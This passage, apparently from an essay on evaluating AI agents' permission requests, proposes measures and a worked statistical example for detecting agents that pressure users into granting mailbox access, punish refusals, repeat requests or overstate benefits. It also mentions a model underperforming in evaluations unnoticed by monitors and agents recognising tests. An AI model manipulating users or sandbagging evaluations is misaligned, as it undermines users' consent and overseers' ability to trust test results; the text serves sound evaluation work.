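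If the agent asks to read mail, send mail, see contacts and open the calendar, but finds the airline refund by reading mail alone, it has used 25 per cent of the permissions it requested. An agent could raise this share by opening the contacts for no reason, so reviewers should decide which permissions the task required, as they did for *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They should also record how long each permission lasts and how much it covers, since "read the airline's messages today" and "always read everything" would otherwise both count as one permission. Low shares are common in computing generally. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one company's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used 1 per cent of their permissions.

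Loss of service after refusal shows whether the agent punishes people for declining:

loss = success rate of an agent that never asked − success rate after a refusal

Testers can compare an agent that never asked for mailbox access with one whose user refused it. Neither agent has the mailbox, so any gap in their results comes from the refusal. If the first completes 60 per cent of bookings and the second completes 45 per cent, the loss is 15 points, and the developer should explain it. For a refund search that can't run without the mailbox, both rates are zero, so the loss is also zero, as it should be when access is necessary. The testers should script the refusals because people who refuse by choice may also have more complicated trips. A developer could still hide a withheld service by making the agent that never asks equally bad, so testers should also compare both agents with the product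 as it was before the request existed.

A repeat request is one for the same or wider access after a clear refusal, when neither the user nor a new task has given the agent a reason to raise the subject again. Testers can refuse access once and then count the repeat requests over, say, 20 further sessions. They should also count hints, such as a remark that the agent could have found a better flight with access to the user's email. The agent must keep its memory between sessions, because otherwise testers will count requests as persistence when the agent has no record of the refusal.

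Testers can check the promised benefit by running the same bookings with and without access to the mailbox. If the agent tells users that connecting it will save them $80 a trip and the average saving is $20, it has overstated the benefit fourfold. Testers should also note whether the agent mentioned that forwarding two receipts would achieve the same result.

The other two measures need real people. One is the percentage who agree to the agent's own request minus the percentage who agree to a neutral one. Each person must be randomly assigned one of the two requests. Someone other than the developer should write the neutral request, since a developer could make its agent look restrained by writing a quite persuasive "neutral" request.

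The last measure is reversal after a cooling-off period. A week later, the testers show people what the permission covers, what could go wrong and which narrower option would have worked, then ask whether they want to keep it. The testers should not preselect either answer, and people should keep the free month whatever they decide, or the reward will continue to influence them. The reversal rate is the share of accepters who now withdraw, again compared with the rate for the neutral request. The testers should also let people who refused reconsider. Otherwise, they will find only mistaken acceptances and miss any users who turned down access they would have been glad to grant.

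### A worked example

Suppose that 1,600 users want the travel agent to find an airline refund, and testers randomly assign them to four groups of 400, since groups of 200 would be too small to learn much from. Two groups see a low-risk request for permission to read the airline's messages once. The other two see a high-risk request for standing permission to read and send any mail. The agent could find the same refund with either permission. In each pair, one group gets a neutral request and the other gets the agent's own wording, which includes a free month. The results below are invented, and the last row adds a clearer explanation for comparison.

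| Request | Accept low risk | Accept high risk | Average acceptance | Drop as risk rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38% | 20% | 29% | 18 points |
| Agent's own wording | 52% | 50% | 51% | 2 points |
| Clearer explanation | 60% | 42% | 51% | 18 points |

The agent's wording raises average acceptance by 22 points. By itself this proves very little, because the clearer explanation raises it by exactly as much. People may simply have understood the benefit better, or decided that a free month was worth having. But users who got the clearer explanation still distinguished between the two kinds of access, and users who got the agent's wording hardly did. The loss of risk sensitivity is

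(38 − 20) − (52 − 50) = 18 − 2 = 16 points

As in the pay-by-risk test from medical research, this loss of sensitivity to risk, not the higher acceptance, is the sign of distorted judgement. The agent's wording raises acceptance by 14 points for the low-risk request and 30 points for the high-risk one, so it has the larger effect on the request that users have more reason to refuse.

The next step is to check whether chance could explain the 16 points. For a percentage p among n people, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The four groups are independent, so their variances add up, and the standard error is the square root of the total:

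√[(0.38 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 400] ≈ 0.047

The standard error is about 4.7 points. The 16-point drop in risk sensitivity is 3.4 times as large, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 25 points. If the wording had no effect on risk sensitivity, a gap this wide would appear in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. With only 100 users in each group, the standard error would double, and a 16-point drop could plausibly be due to chance. The testers would need about 1,100 users per group to reliably detect a drop half as large.

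Percentages can mislead when nearly everyone accepts, because there is little room for a gap between low and high risk. Acceptance of 50 and 52 per cent leaves plenty of room, and comparing odds leads to the same conclusion. High risk multiplies the odds of accepting the neutral request by 0.41 and the odds of accepting the agent's request by 0.92. The ratio of the second figure to the first is about 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.4. This ratio is above the threshold of 2.0 that Halpern's team used, but the interval includes values below it.

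In this design, the testers set the risk themselves, whereas the medical studies relied on how risky patients thought a trial was. Testers can therefore detect the distortion whether users ignore the danger or fail to see it.

The result could still have an innocent explanation. The agent might have truthfully told users that the app asks for confirmation before it sends any mail, which would make the high-risk access less risky than the neutral request suggested. It might also have mentioned a benefit that only the wider access brings. Both versions of the request should therefore describe the same safeguards and benefits. The agent's request also combined persuasive wording with a free month, so comparing the four groups can't show whether the wording or the free month impaired consent. Adding two groups that both receive the neutral wording and the free month would separate the effects.

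Even then, the neutral group might have been too cautious, and the agent might have talked people out of a groundless fear. Withdrawals during the cooling-off period help to test this. Suppose that 12 of the 80 people (15 per cent) who accepted the neutral version of the high-risk request withdraw after a week, compared with 90 of the 200 (45 per cent) who accepted the agent's version. Any attractive offer is likely to produce some extra reversals, because it brings in people who were close to refusing. But a difference of 30 percentage points, on top of the lost sensitivity to risk, would be hard to explain by the agent having informed people better.

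### Simulated users and suspicious models

Recruiting 1,600 people for every new model is slow and expensive, so developers will want to simulate them. Simulated users work well enough for the measures of conduct, where they only have to refuse when instructed and keep refusing. They are much less reliable for acceptance and reversal. A language model has no private mail and nothing to lose by connecting a mailbox, so its answer is at best a guess about what a person would do. Simulation can also change the agent's conduct. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics more often in conversations with synthetic participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently.

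Results from one group of real people may not apply to another either. In the same experiments, Gemini had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. A developer that tests its travel agent only on well-off Londoners would learn little about how the free month affects people who would need several days' wages to pay for it.

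The agent may also realise that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this as a limit of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. When researchers pushed the model to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Nobody has shown that an agent would hide its pressure on users in this way unprompted, but if a test uses an obviously artificial mailbox and finds no pressure, the result deserves some suspicion. Anthropic starts some of its audit sessions from real sessions to make them more convincing, but does so sparingly because material from one model can look unnatural to the next.

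A better check is to test the agent at work, where it has no artificial setting to recognise. The developer could replace the agent's request with a neutral one for a small random share of real customers, then compare how often each group accepts and later disconnects. Developers already run experiments like this to find out which button people click, so the test is technically feasible.

### Dependence that takes months to develop

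A week's cooling-off period can reveal a hasty decision, but not the pressure that builds when someone relies on an agent for a year. A user might refuse to connect a mailbox in January, when switching to another app would take ten minutes. By December, the agent holds their bookings, passport details and preferences, so the same request is much harder to refuse. A test with new users would miss this pressure. Anthropic lists very long interactions among the blind spots of its audit, and Sturgeon and colleagues call for tests that cover many sessions.

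Testers could randomly assign users to receive the request either in their first week or after six months. If acceptance of high-risk access rises with time while acceptance of low-risk access barely changes, users may have become dependent, though they may also have learned to trust an agent that deserves it. To distinguish the two, testers could offer half of each group a free and complete transfer of their bookings to a rival before making the request. Easier leaving should make dependent users more willing to refuse, but it gives users who simply trust the agent no reason to change their answer.

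### Experimenting on people's consent

An experiment on pressure has to pressure people, usually without warning them, because those who know the purpose will be on their guard. Akbulut and colleagues worked under a review board chaired by independent academics. They invented the funds, charities and supplements, so nobody could lose savings or take anything harmful on the model's advice. At the end, participants received a text and video explanation and had to pass a quiz on it.

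A permission test needs similar protection, but it has to use participants' own mailboxes, because people won't take much care over an imaginary one. Testers can let participants go through the real steps, then stop the connection as soon as a participant clicks "allow", before the agent reads anything. This also protects everyone who has written to the participants. For the cooling-off interview, participants could use their own device to look through a sample of the messages the permission would have covered.

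The reviewers should set limits on the pressure. An expiring fare for a beach weekend may be acceptable, but testers shouldn't delay a request until the last minute for someone trying to reach a dying relative. Testers should give the free month to everyone at the end, including those who refused, and let participants withdraw their data once they know what the study was about. The same safeguards should apply when a developer experiments on its own customers, who never volunteered and may have far more at stake.

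A developer that wants to apply more pressure could also use the results to learn which wording best overcomes people's caution. Before the experiment begins, the developer should commit to dropping any wording that raises acceptance by making people less sensitive to risk, and to letting an outside group check that it has done so.
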